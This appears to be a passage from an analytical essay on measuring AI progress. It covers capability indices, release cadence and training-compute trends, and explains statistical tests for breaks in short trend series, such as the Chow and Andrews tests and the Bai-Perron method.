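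Many of the small steps may not be real. Fifteen of the records after GPT-4 have intervals, and only five of those intervals lie entirely above the previous record's central score. Epoch AI also revises its estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's score was 154.0 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September table, a change larger than four of the 17 steps.

### Why some series record every small gain

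The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss on unseen text as fast as possible, using a fixed set of eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A later count in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* has 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up.

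The contest had a new record about every nine days, and the average record cut training time by about 4.4%. Even record 12, which adopted a newly released software library and gained 30%, equaled less than two months of progress at the average pace. Someone who checked once a year would have seen training become more than six times as fast from one check to the next.

The shape of the curve depends on whether the horizontal axis shows dates or record numbers. The first 20 records took about eight months, or 2.5 a month, and the other 57 took about 14 months, or roughly four a month. If each record had cut the time by the same percentage, a logarithmic chart by record number would show a straight line, but on a logarithmic chart by date the line would become about 1.6 times as steep from January 2025. A chart by record number also doesn't show how much time passed between records, because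 it spaces them evenly.

Neither chart shows failed attempts. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The smoothness of the record is therefore weak evidence of how smoothly research advances from day to day.

Progress in the speedrun is smooth partly because anyone can submit a tiny gain and others can check it cheaply. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas together account for a 21-fold speed-up, out of a 31-fold total. A company training a frontier model spends far more per attempt, so it has reason to bundle many such ideas into one release.

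Academic incentives can have a similar effect. According to the forum post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. Its example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. The paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, from 4.94% to 4.82%, although today's models would do much worse without it. On this account, a large advance first appears on the chart as a small step, and the rest of its benefit appears later, when other researchers set new records.

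This is only one example, and another technique mentioned in the post, residual connections, seems to have beaten the record by a wide margin. According to a reply, the habit fills in the curve but doesn't rule out real jumps. It does suggest that a field with different incentives, such as one where companies keep their methods secret, could produce a more jagged curve from the same sequence of discoveries.

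### How release cadence has changed

The ECI table gives a rough measure of how often companies release models. The counts below cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with models that one company released on the same day counted as one release.

| Period | Releases by the three companies | New ECI records, all companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 6 |
| 2025 | 28 | 7 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 19 (31 a year) | 4 (6.5 a year) |

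The three companies now release models almost four times as often as in 2023. Records have come at nearly the same rate since 2024 because many of the extra releases are smaller, cheaper versions. Excluding the 352-day wait before Claude 3 Opus, the average wait for a record fell only from 58 days in 2024 to 51 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. More frequent releases therefore do little to explain the smaller steps since o1. These counts are minimums because the table omits models with too few benchmark results.

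Evaluators also add gaps. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and sometimes skips a model. In mid-2026 its page still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The wait also varies widely, based on a comparison of METR's update log with release dates. METR published its result for o3 on the day of release, but took 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro and 55 days for GPT-5.2.

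Plotting each result on its model's release date avoids most of the distortion caused by delays in adding results, but the end of the chart can still mislead because recent models may be missing. In January 2026, METR's page included neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2. Between 3 and 20 February, METR added both, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A reader who dated results by when they appeared on the page would have seen a burst of progress that month.

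Companies also have unreleased models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that appear in charts Kaplan published. Lifland notes that one internal model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of ECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter estimates that Anthropic's index has lately risen by about 2 points a month, so the gap would equal three and a half months of progress. The commenter also warns that the index's weights may have changed, since an earlier Anthropic document gave a similar model, Mythos 5.2, only 177.1.

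Including internal models in a chart can fill the gaps between public releases and make the trend smoother. It can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose public models trail internal ones by three months, and the frontier rises 14 points a year. An internal model will then sit 3.5 points above the line through the public models, so a chart that includes internal models only for the latest months will turn upward at the end.

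### The frontier as a maximum over companies

The frontier can speed up even when no company does. Suppose company A starts at 100 and gains 6 points a year, while company B starts at 90 and gains 12. A leads for the first 20 months. Then B overtakes it, and the frontier's pace immediately doubles from 6 to 12 points a year. If every company improves at a constant rate, the frontier's pace can never fall. A company behind the leader can also speed up without affecting the frontier until it takes the lead.

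In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used this point in November 2026 to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. In this account, OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024 and took over the frontier, while Anthropic kept its old pace until late 2025, then roughly doubled it and caught up. Both speedups may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. The post disputes the popular view that the frontier itself sped up twice, first in 2024 because of reasoning models and again since late 2025 because AI was helping with its own development.

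The September table can be used to test the dates and the sizes. Each rate below is the slope of a least-squares line through one company's best-so-far series.

| Company | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, without the March version of GPT-4 | June 2023 to August 2024 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to June 2024 | 10.7 |
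| Anthropic | June 2024 to September 2025 | 13.2 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 18.9 |

OpenAI's pace of progress rose sharply with its first reasoning models. OpenAI also set 10 of the 13 frontier records from o1-mini to Fable 5, so the frontier's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace changed little in 2024.

The sizes of the speed-ups fit less well. OpenAI's is sevenfold with the March version of GPT-4 and about twofold without it. Anthropic's is only 1.4-fold. Replacing Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5, from July, lowers it to 1.3, while including Fable 5.2 at 173 raises it to 1.7. Each of these late segments is based on six or seven models.

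The proposed cause, reinforcement learning, is harder to test. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model produced Anthropic's largest gain in the table, 7.5 points, but the next two records added only 1.2 and 1.4 points. If reinforcement learning explains the later bend, the amount used must have mattered more than its introduction. nostalgebraist's phrase "large-scale" is consistent with this, but we can't tell from benchmark scores how much of that training each company did.

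Google's scores don't fit a general speed-up in late 2025 either. Its best score rose by 20.4 points in the 14 months to November 2025, but by only 4.1 in the next nine months. However, all but one of Google's records and near-records since November come from Flash, its cheaper line, so a single new flagship model could change this comparison.

### Anthropic's index and the models it includes

Most of the recent debate concerns Anthropic's version of ECI, which adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company in the second half of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

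With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Nostalgebraist's account would also predict the fall, since a company that speeds up while behind its competitors changes its own trend more than it changes the overall frontier.

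METR thinks that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the result as confirmation that AI development is already self-reinforcing. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

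The chart of the index was public, however, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with different selections of models. The results depend heavily on how one treats Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026. When dprkay left out the mid-sized Sonnet models and allowed for both a jump in level and a change of slope at Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. If the change of slope came ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

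Leaving out the Mythos models as well made the recent trend steeper, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. The remaining models started from further behind and were catching up, which could explain the steeper trend even if Mythos caused the bend. dprkay suggests that they may have learned from Mythos's outputs. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the weaker models would overtake the stronger ones.

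Internal models matter less here. Two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the entire speedup could be noise.

The evidence for some speed-up at Anthropic is fairly good, since every version of the fit shows one. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, because the estimate changes by more than half when the analyst changes which models to count.

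### What one model ahead of trend can show

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its index had followed a steady line except for the last point, which was above it. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic fitted a line with a break to the index at that time, and that the increase in growth depended on where the new segment started, even though the last point was the same. When the segment started at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. When it started at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

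The factor is so unstable because the later start leaves almost nothing in the new segment except the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more and came out two months later. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos Preview was roughly four months early.

A single data point cannot distinguish a one-time jump in level from a change in slope. In the formula c + d·(t − T), one new score gives one equation for two unknowns, the jump c and the change in slope d. A one-time gain of 5 points would fit the score exactly, and so would a faster pace since Opus 4.6, but the forecasts for a year later would differ by about 30 points. Scores from later models are needed to tell which explanation is right, and those in METR's chart are evidence against a jump alone. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly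 cautions that a single result on agentic tasks might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company cannot sustain.

How far a model scores above Epoch AI's line also depends on the date assigned to it. Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, came out in June and scored only half a point above the line. If Mythos Preview was equally capable, it would have been about 3 points above the line when Anthropic announced it in April. Most of that lead would come from the earlier date.

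## How the selection of models shapes trends in training compute

Unlike capability scores, training compute doesn't have to be graded and is always measured in the same unit, the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is a single addition or multiplication. But researchers still have to choose which models to plot and where a fitted line should start and end. Published doubling times for periods since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

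### OpenAI's 15 systems

The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute". It covered 15 fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had in 2012.

OpenAI also listed some important results that had needed little compute, but left them out of the fit. The original transformer, from June 2017, used only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute would double every 14 months along a line from AlexNet to the transformer. OpenAI's rule makes sense for studying the biggest training runs, but the trend does not describe typical ones.

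The trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021) found in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero helps explain both the fast growth up to 2017 and the near-standstill afterwards. In a least-squares fit, raising a single point k by an amount e changes the slope by

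e × (t_k − t̄) / Σ (t_i − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. An unusually high point makes the line steeper if it comes near the end of the series and flatter if it comes near the start. Suppose five models come out a year apart, and compute grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months. If the last model used 100 times as much compute as the trend implies, the fitted line doubles every 3.6 months. If the first model did, the line doubles every 18 months.

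### Three eras in 123 systems

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onward were too new for the notability test, so the researchers relied on their own judgment. They dropped a few systems that used far less compute than others of the same period, often in new fields such as poker.

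| Era | Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, without the largest models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The growth rate of training compute changed around 2010, without a visible jump in the level of compute. The doubling time afterwards is 5.6 months if the new era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, so the choice of date matters little. OpenAI had found a similar change when it added older systems to its data.

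The end date matters more. For 31 models from AlexNet to December 2017, roughly the period OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months. Extending the period to February 2022, which added 62 models, raised the doubling time to 5.7 months. So most of the difference from OpenAI's estimate disappears when both analyses cover the same years.

The 62 later models have a doubling time of 4.5 months on their own, so compute grows faster within each half than across the whole dataset. This is possible because the two trend lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the second starts some 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The split comes just after several very large game-playing systems, which pull up the end of the first line. Without the largest models, the drop is only about fivefold. A badly placed breakpoint can therefore create a jump in level,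 in this case a downward one.

### A level jump or a second population

In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, the trend line for large models starts in 2016 at more than 1,000 times the training compute of the line for other models. By AI Impacts' method, that puts the large models almost five years ahead of the older trend.

One reading is that the trend in training compute jumped to a higher level in late 2015, when DeepMind built the first AlphaGo. The other is that ordinary projects continued as before while a few rich companies started a separate class of flagship projects. Both readings fit the same data but lead to different forecasts. If the trend only jumped, compute for the largest models would return to growing at the old pace. If flagship projects are a separate class, their compute can grow at a different pace, and the trend in ordinary models is then little help in predicting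 it.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second reading, partly because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. They also cite a sharp change in spending, with rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3. But these costs fall over time, which would also fit a one-time jump in spending on AlphaGo Zero.

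The way Sevilla and colleagues separated the groups makes the second population hard to confirm. They first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a cutoff that reproduced their choice. The cutoff was 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date, on a logarithmic scale. On a bell curve, 22% of cases lie above that point, which would be about 19 of the 83 models since 2016. They found 20, so a single population with a wide spread could have produced a "large-scale" group of about the same size.

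With a looser cutoff of 0.54, the group has 32 models, compared with about 24 expected from a bell curve, which is some evidence for a second population. But the groups are not clearly separated. Sevilla and colleagues name 13 models that could reasonably go in either and say they are not confident in the distinction. The two trend lines also cannot both continue for long, because the gap between them shrank from more than 1,000-fold in 2016 to about 30-fold in 2022.

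Another way to study the largest models is to keep only those that set a compute record. Two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect the resulting trend. Leaving them out shortens the doubling time since 2016 from 8.5 months to 7.5. It also raises the number of records from seven to nine, because later models no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute.

### One dataset, eight growth rates

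By May 2024, Epoch AI had expanded this dataset to include compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 study. It also replaced the cutoff based on standard deviations with a simpler one, which keeps a model if it was among the ten largest at its release. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on which models are included.

| Models included | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
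|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | from 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | from 2018 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Large models by the 2022 cutoff | from 2010 | 3.7× | 6.4 months |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
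| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | five models | 10.9× | 3.5 months |

Training compute grew fastest for language models because they started from a low level and were catching up with the largest models in other fields. Growth slowed around 2020, when they caught up. Compute for the GPT series appears to have grown even faster, but that estimate rests on only five models, and its 90% interval runs from 4x to 63x per year.

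Keeping the 5 or 20 largest models instead of the 10 largest gives almost the same growth rate, 5.2 to 5.4 times a year since 2010.

The slowdown around 2018 is less certain. Epoch AI suggests that researchers could scale up quickly before then because their experiments were small compared with the available hardware, while runs above 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. It excludes the two AlphaGo systems because most of their compute went into simulating games. The size of the slowdown also depends on whether the fitted line is allowed to jump at the breakpoint. If it is, growth since 2018 is 4.8 times a year without the AlphaGo systems and 4.4 with them, so most of the difference between 4.2 and 3.3 disappears.

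These differences compound in forecasts. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year across all notable models and 6.9 a year among the largest. Extrapolating at those rates from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model at GPT-4's release 34 months later. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is well inside that ninefold range.

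### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

Companies often do not publish the compute behind their best models. If the size of the model and its training data are known, Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends counting operations. For a language model based on the transformer,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, usually 30–50%. If the hardware is also unknown, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known.

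The 90% ranges extend by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best estimates, 10 for the middle group and 31 for the most speculative, which include GPT-4. If compute grows fivefold a year, these factors correspond to about 8, 17 and 26 months of growth. Independent errors mostly cancel out in a long trend with many models, but not in a short stretch after a suspected break. With two models released two years apart, a threefold error in one can make fivefold yearly growth look like 2.9-fold or 8.7-fold.

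Errors that affect all new models in the same way are worse, because adding more models does not remove them. Newer models tend to get better scores from the same training compute, so estimating their compute from their scores gives figures that are too high. This could make growth appear to speed up when it hasn't. For this reason, Epoch AI gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also gives none for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores depend partly on extra compute used while answering. Its list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has high-precision estimates for nine and no figure for eight.

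### The largest training runs and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The estimate is based on the top five models at any time.

Estimated growth in training compute can vary widely depending on which models are compared. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4 had two years earlier, which works out to about fivefold growth a year. GPT-4.5 came out the same month, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies growth of 1.8 times a year. But Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, and in its tests such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as 5. With a fivefold error in either direction, the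 true rate could be anywhere from a slight decline to fourfold growth a year.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3's. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 3, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A chart of known records would show almost no growth since early 2025, but larger runs may be missing because companies have not disclosed enough to estimate them.

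Growth estimates for AI chips depend heavily on the start date. In January 2026, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October, Epoch AI put growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. The later start leaves out 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

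Coverage also changes over time. Epoch AI has data for Nvidia from 2022, for Google from 2023 and for other designers only from 2024, so adding up the available figures would exaggerate early growth. Most companies do not disclose exact sales, and Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue.

Epoch AI puts the world's stock of AI chips in 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If capacity keeps growing at that rate and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of capacity will nearly double every year. This cannot go on indefinitely, so the growth of training runs will eventually have to slow unless chip production speeds up.

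### Why compute and scores can move separately

Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from greater scale. But compute and scores can speed up or jump at different times. The top ECI scores rose faster after reasoning models arrived, while Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate. The comparison is imperfect because the compute of many reasoning models is unknown.

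Grok-3 used about nine times as much training compute as any earlier model for which Epoch AI's list gives a figure, but it never held the ECI record. Epoch AI estimates that o1-mini, which raised the ECI record more than any other model did, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

GPT-5 set an ECI record in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's shift towards post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining. This comparison covers only the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

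## How to test for a break in a short, uneven series

A trend line with a break in it always fits at least as well as one straight line, because it has more numbers to adjust. Economists have tests for whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. Most of these tests assume long, regular series, but many AI trends have fewer than twenty points.

### The Chow test for a date fixed in advance

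Gregory Chow's test of 1960 compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a known date. Each fit leaves a sum of squared residuals (SSR), the squared gaps between the line and the data added together. With n points and k parameters per line (two for a straight line, its level and its slope), the statistic is

F = [(SSR of one line − SSR of two lines) / k] / [SSR of two lines / (n − 2k)]

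The top half is the improvement per extra parameter, and the bottom half estimates the noise.

The invented series below follows a line that rises 2 points per model up to the fifth model and 4 points per model after that, with errors of at most one point.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 101 | 101 | 104 | 105 | 109 | 113 | 115 | 120 | 123 | 129 |

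A single line leaves an SSR of 28.6, and two lines split after the fifth model leave 8.0. F is therefore (20.6 / 2) / (8.0 / 6), or 7.7. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, F exceeds 5.14 in 5% of series without a break and exceeds 7.7 in about 2%, so this result would count as significant at the 5% level.

A test can give a significant result at a date when the trend did not break. Splitting the same series after the third, fourth, sixth or seventh model gives F values of 11.2, 11.4, 5.8 and 5.3, all above the critical value of 5.14. *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) shows the same effect in 200 simulated points where the relationship between two variables changed at the midpoint. F was 374 at the true date, but 11 and 18 at dates a quarter of the sample away. When the relationship drifted at random throughout, with no single break, F at the midpoint was 80.

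### Why searching for the date raises the bar

Often the date of the break is unknown. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest value. Searching many dates makes a large F more likely to arise from noise alone, so the usual critical values are too low. Andrews (1993) derived the correct ones in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* and recomputed them in a corrigendum (Andrews, 2003). The table below gives the critical values for k × F in long series when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data.

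| Parameters that may change | 5% critical value, fixed date | 5% critical value, searched date | Chance of exceeding the searched value at a fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 | 0.29% |
| 3 | 7.81 | 14.13 | 0.27% |

With two parameters, searching for the break date is equivalent to running about 18 independent tests at the higher threshold. An analyst who searched for the best date but kept the threshold of 5.99 would find a break in more than a third of series that have none. Even a search confined to the middle fifth of the data requires a threshold of 9.13.

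In the invented series, k × F is largest for a break after the fourth model, where it is 22.7. This is far above 15.56, Andrews's 1% critical value for long series. But with only ten points and no real break, k × F would be at least 22.7 about 0.9% of the time even at a single date chosen in advance. Five dates leave at least three points on each side, so the chance that the largest of the five values is that high could be up to 4.6%. The evidence for a break is therefore much weaker than the comparison with Andrews's value suggests.

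Andrews's critical values also assume that the explanatory variable has no trend, so they don't apply when that variable is time. According to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), variables with a trend need different distributions, and strongly correlated errors can make the tests unreliable.

Even two hundred points may be too few for tabulated p-values to be reliable. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-parameter model for forecasting US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 in Andrews's table. Hansen then simulated data without a break, using the same explanatory variables and the noise from the original fit, and repeated the search on each simulated series. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

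The date of a break can be even less certain. For the same model, one standard method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011. Hansen also warns that these tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a series, where forecasters most need to find them.

### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss two that cancel each other out, such as a slow year between two fast periods. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at once. For a given number of breaks and a minimum segment length, it finds the break dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals (SSR).

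Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. In a series of 100 points, three breaks can fall in 156,849 ways, but there are only 5,050 possible segments. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, describe an algorithm that measures each segment once and builds up the best combination:

best SSR for j + 1 segments up to point m = minimum over s of (best SSR for j segments up to s + SSR of points s + 1 to m)

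Adding a break never raises the total SSR, so the analyst needs another way to choose the number of breaks. Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a limit, usually five. If that test finds evidence of a break, the analyst checks whether each further break improves the fit by more than chance would. They warn against mechanically applying this second check starting from zero breaks, because it often stops too early.

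The method suits AI data poorly. A straight line through two points always fits perfectly, so each segment needs at least three points and preferably many more. With a minimum of five points per segment, the method could find at most two breaks in a series of 18 frontier records. According to the software company Estima, it also cannot fit a trend that changes slope without a jump in level.

### Joined segments and the BIC

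Segmented regression can fit a change of slope without a jump. It uses a single formula,

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − T)

in which the two lines meet at T. The analyst tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest SSR.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models of different shapes by adding a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(SSR / n) + p × ln n

Here p is the number of parameters, including the date of any break, and a lower BIC is better. The table gives BIC values for the ten invented scores.

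| Shape | Parameters | SSR | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 28.6 | 15.1 |
| Two separate lines, best date | 5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Two joined lines, best date | 4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 4.8 | −0.3 |

The quadratic has the lowest BIC, even though the scores came from two straight lines, because the small errors happened to make the bend look gradual. With ten points, the data can show that progress sped up but not whether it did so at a particular moment.

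The BIC also makes a break easier to accept in short series than Andrews's critical values do. Replacing one line with two separate lines adds three parameters, including the break date, so the penalty is 3 × ln n. For ten points the penalty is 6.9, while Andrews's critical value for a two-parameter break is 11.72. The two thresholds are equal at about 50 points. Casini and Perron report that in simulations, sequential tests found the right number of breaks more reliably than information criteria did.

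### How averaging spreads out a jump

Averages over time can make successive changes look related when they are not. In 1960 the economist Holbrook Working showed this for random walks, series in which each step is independent of the last, as a simple model of market prices would have it. If someone averages such a series over intervals of m steps each, the correlation between one change in the average and the next is

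(m² − 1) / (2 × (2m² + 1))

This is zero when m is 1, 0.17 when m is 2 and almost 0.25 when m is 12.

The correlation arises because a step partway through an interval changes that interval's average by only part of the step's size, and the rest appears in the next interval's average. Suppose a capability score jumps by 8 points on 1 October and otherwise stays the same. The yearly average rises by 2 points that year and 6 the next, so a one-day jump looks like two years of faster progress.

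Working's result applies to averages, and the effect disappears if the analyst records the value at the end of each interval instead. Correlations in averaged data can still be real. Alfred Cowles corrected an earlier study of stock prices for the averaging effect and still found mixed signs of dependence. For AI trends, the effect matters when a chart shows the average score of all models released in a year, but not when it shows the best score each December.

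### False regime shifts in slowly varying noise

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO), an index of sea surface temperatures in the North Pacific. It seemed to switch abruptly between long-lasting states, or regimes, most famously in 1976–77. But slow random variation can look much the same. A simple form, called red noise, is

value now = ρ × previous value + new random shock

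When ρ is close to 1, the series can stay above or below its average for years without any change in the process behind it.

Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, generated independent random series with the same mix of fast and slow variation as the Pacific Decadal Oscillation. They found that a method researchers had used to identify regime shifts was likely to identify them in these series too. The method put many climate and biological records on the same scale, flipped the sign of those that fell at the suspected date, and averaged them all.

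Flipping every record that steps down guarantees an upward step in the average, even if the records are unrelated. With ten readings on each side of the date and independent noise, the average step is 0.36 standard deviations. With red noise and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between neighboring readings, it is 0.70, because averaging ten correlated readings removes less noise.

Serial correlation also makes tests on single series unreliable. Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, simulated 1,000 series without shifts for each level of serial correlation (ρ) and tested them with a method designed to give false alarms in 10% of them. At ρ = 0.8, it gave false alarms in almost 50%. Subtracting ρ times the previous value from each reading removes most of the excess false alarms if the estimate of ρ is good, but it also makes real shifts harder to detect. For a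 shift of two standard deviations, the detection rate fell from 90% without serial correlation to 25% at ρ = 0.6.

Rodionov estimated ρ at 0.46, and the main shifts in the PDO, in 1948 and 1976, remained highly significant after the correction. They would lose significance only at a ρ of 0.8 or more, well above the 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.66. A suspected shift in 1999 did disappear, though only seven years of data followed it.

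In *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific* (2006), Overland, Percival and Mofjeld pointed out that researchers use "regime" in two ways. Some mean separate stable states of the climate, while others mean any period of several years with a different average, which random variation can also produce. Rudnick and Davis replied in *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006) that they had shown a high rate of false positives and had not concluded whether true regimes exist.

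*North Pacific regime shifts* (Overland, Rodionov and colleagues, 2008) describes a comparison of three models on 104 years of data for the Pacific Decadal Oscillation. One model switched between fixed states, and the other two were forms of slowly varying noise. All three fitted the data, and telling them apart would take several hundred years of observations.

AI progress has a similar source of slow variation, because models share data, methods and hardware with their predecessors. If one company's training recipe works unusually well, several releases in a row may lie above the trend. A test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence for a break.

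### Rates that depend on the length of the interval

In 1981 the geologist Peter Sadler compared nearly 25,000 measured rates of sediment accumulation and found that rates measured over longer intervals tended to be lower. Sediment arrives in bursts separated by long gaps, and sometimes erodes. If a site gains 10 millimeters in one year and nothing in the next nine, its rate is 10 millimeters a year over the first year but 1 millimeter a year over the decade. Geologists also tend to measure short intervals where sediment is present, which leaves out the years when nothing accumulated.

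Researchers can date recent sediments over much shorter intervals than ancient ones, so a simple comparison may suggest that sedimentation has sped up even if its long-run rate has not changed.

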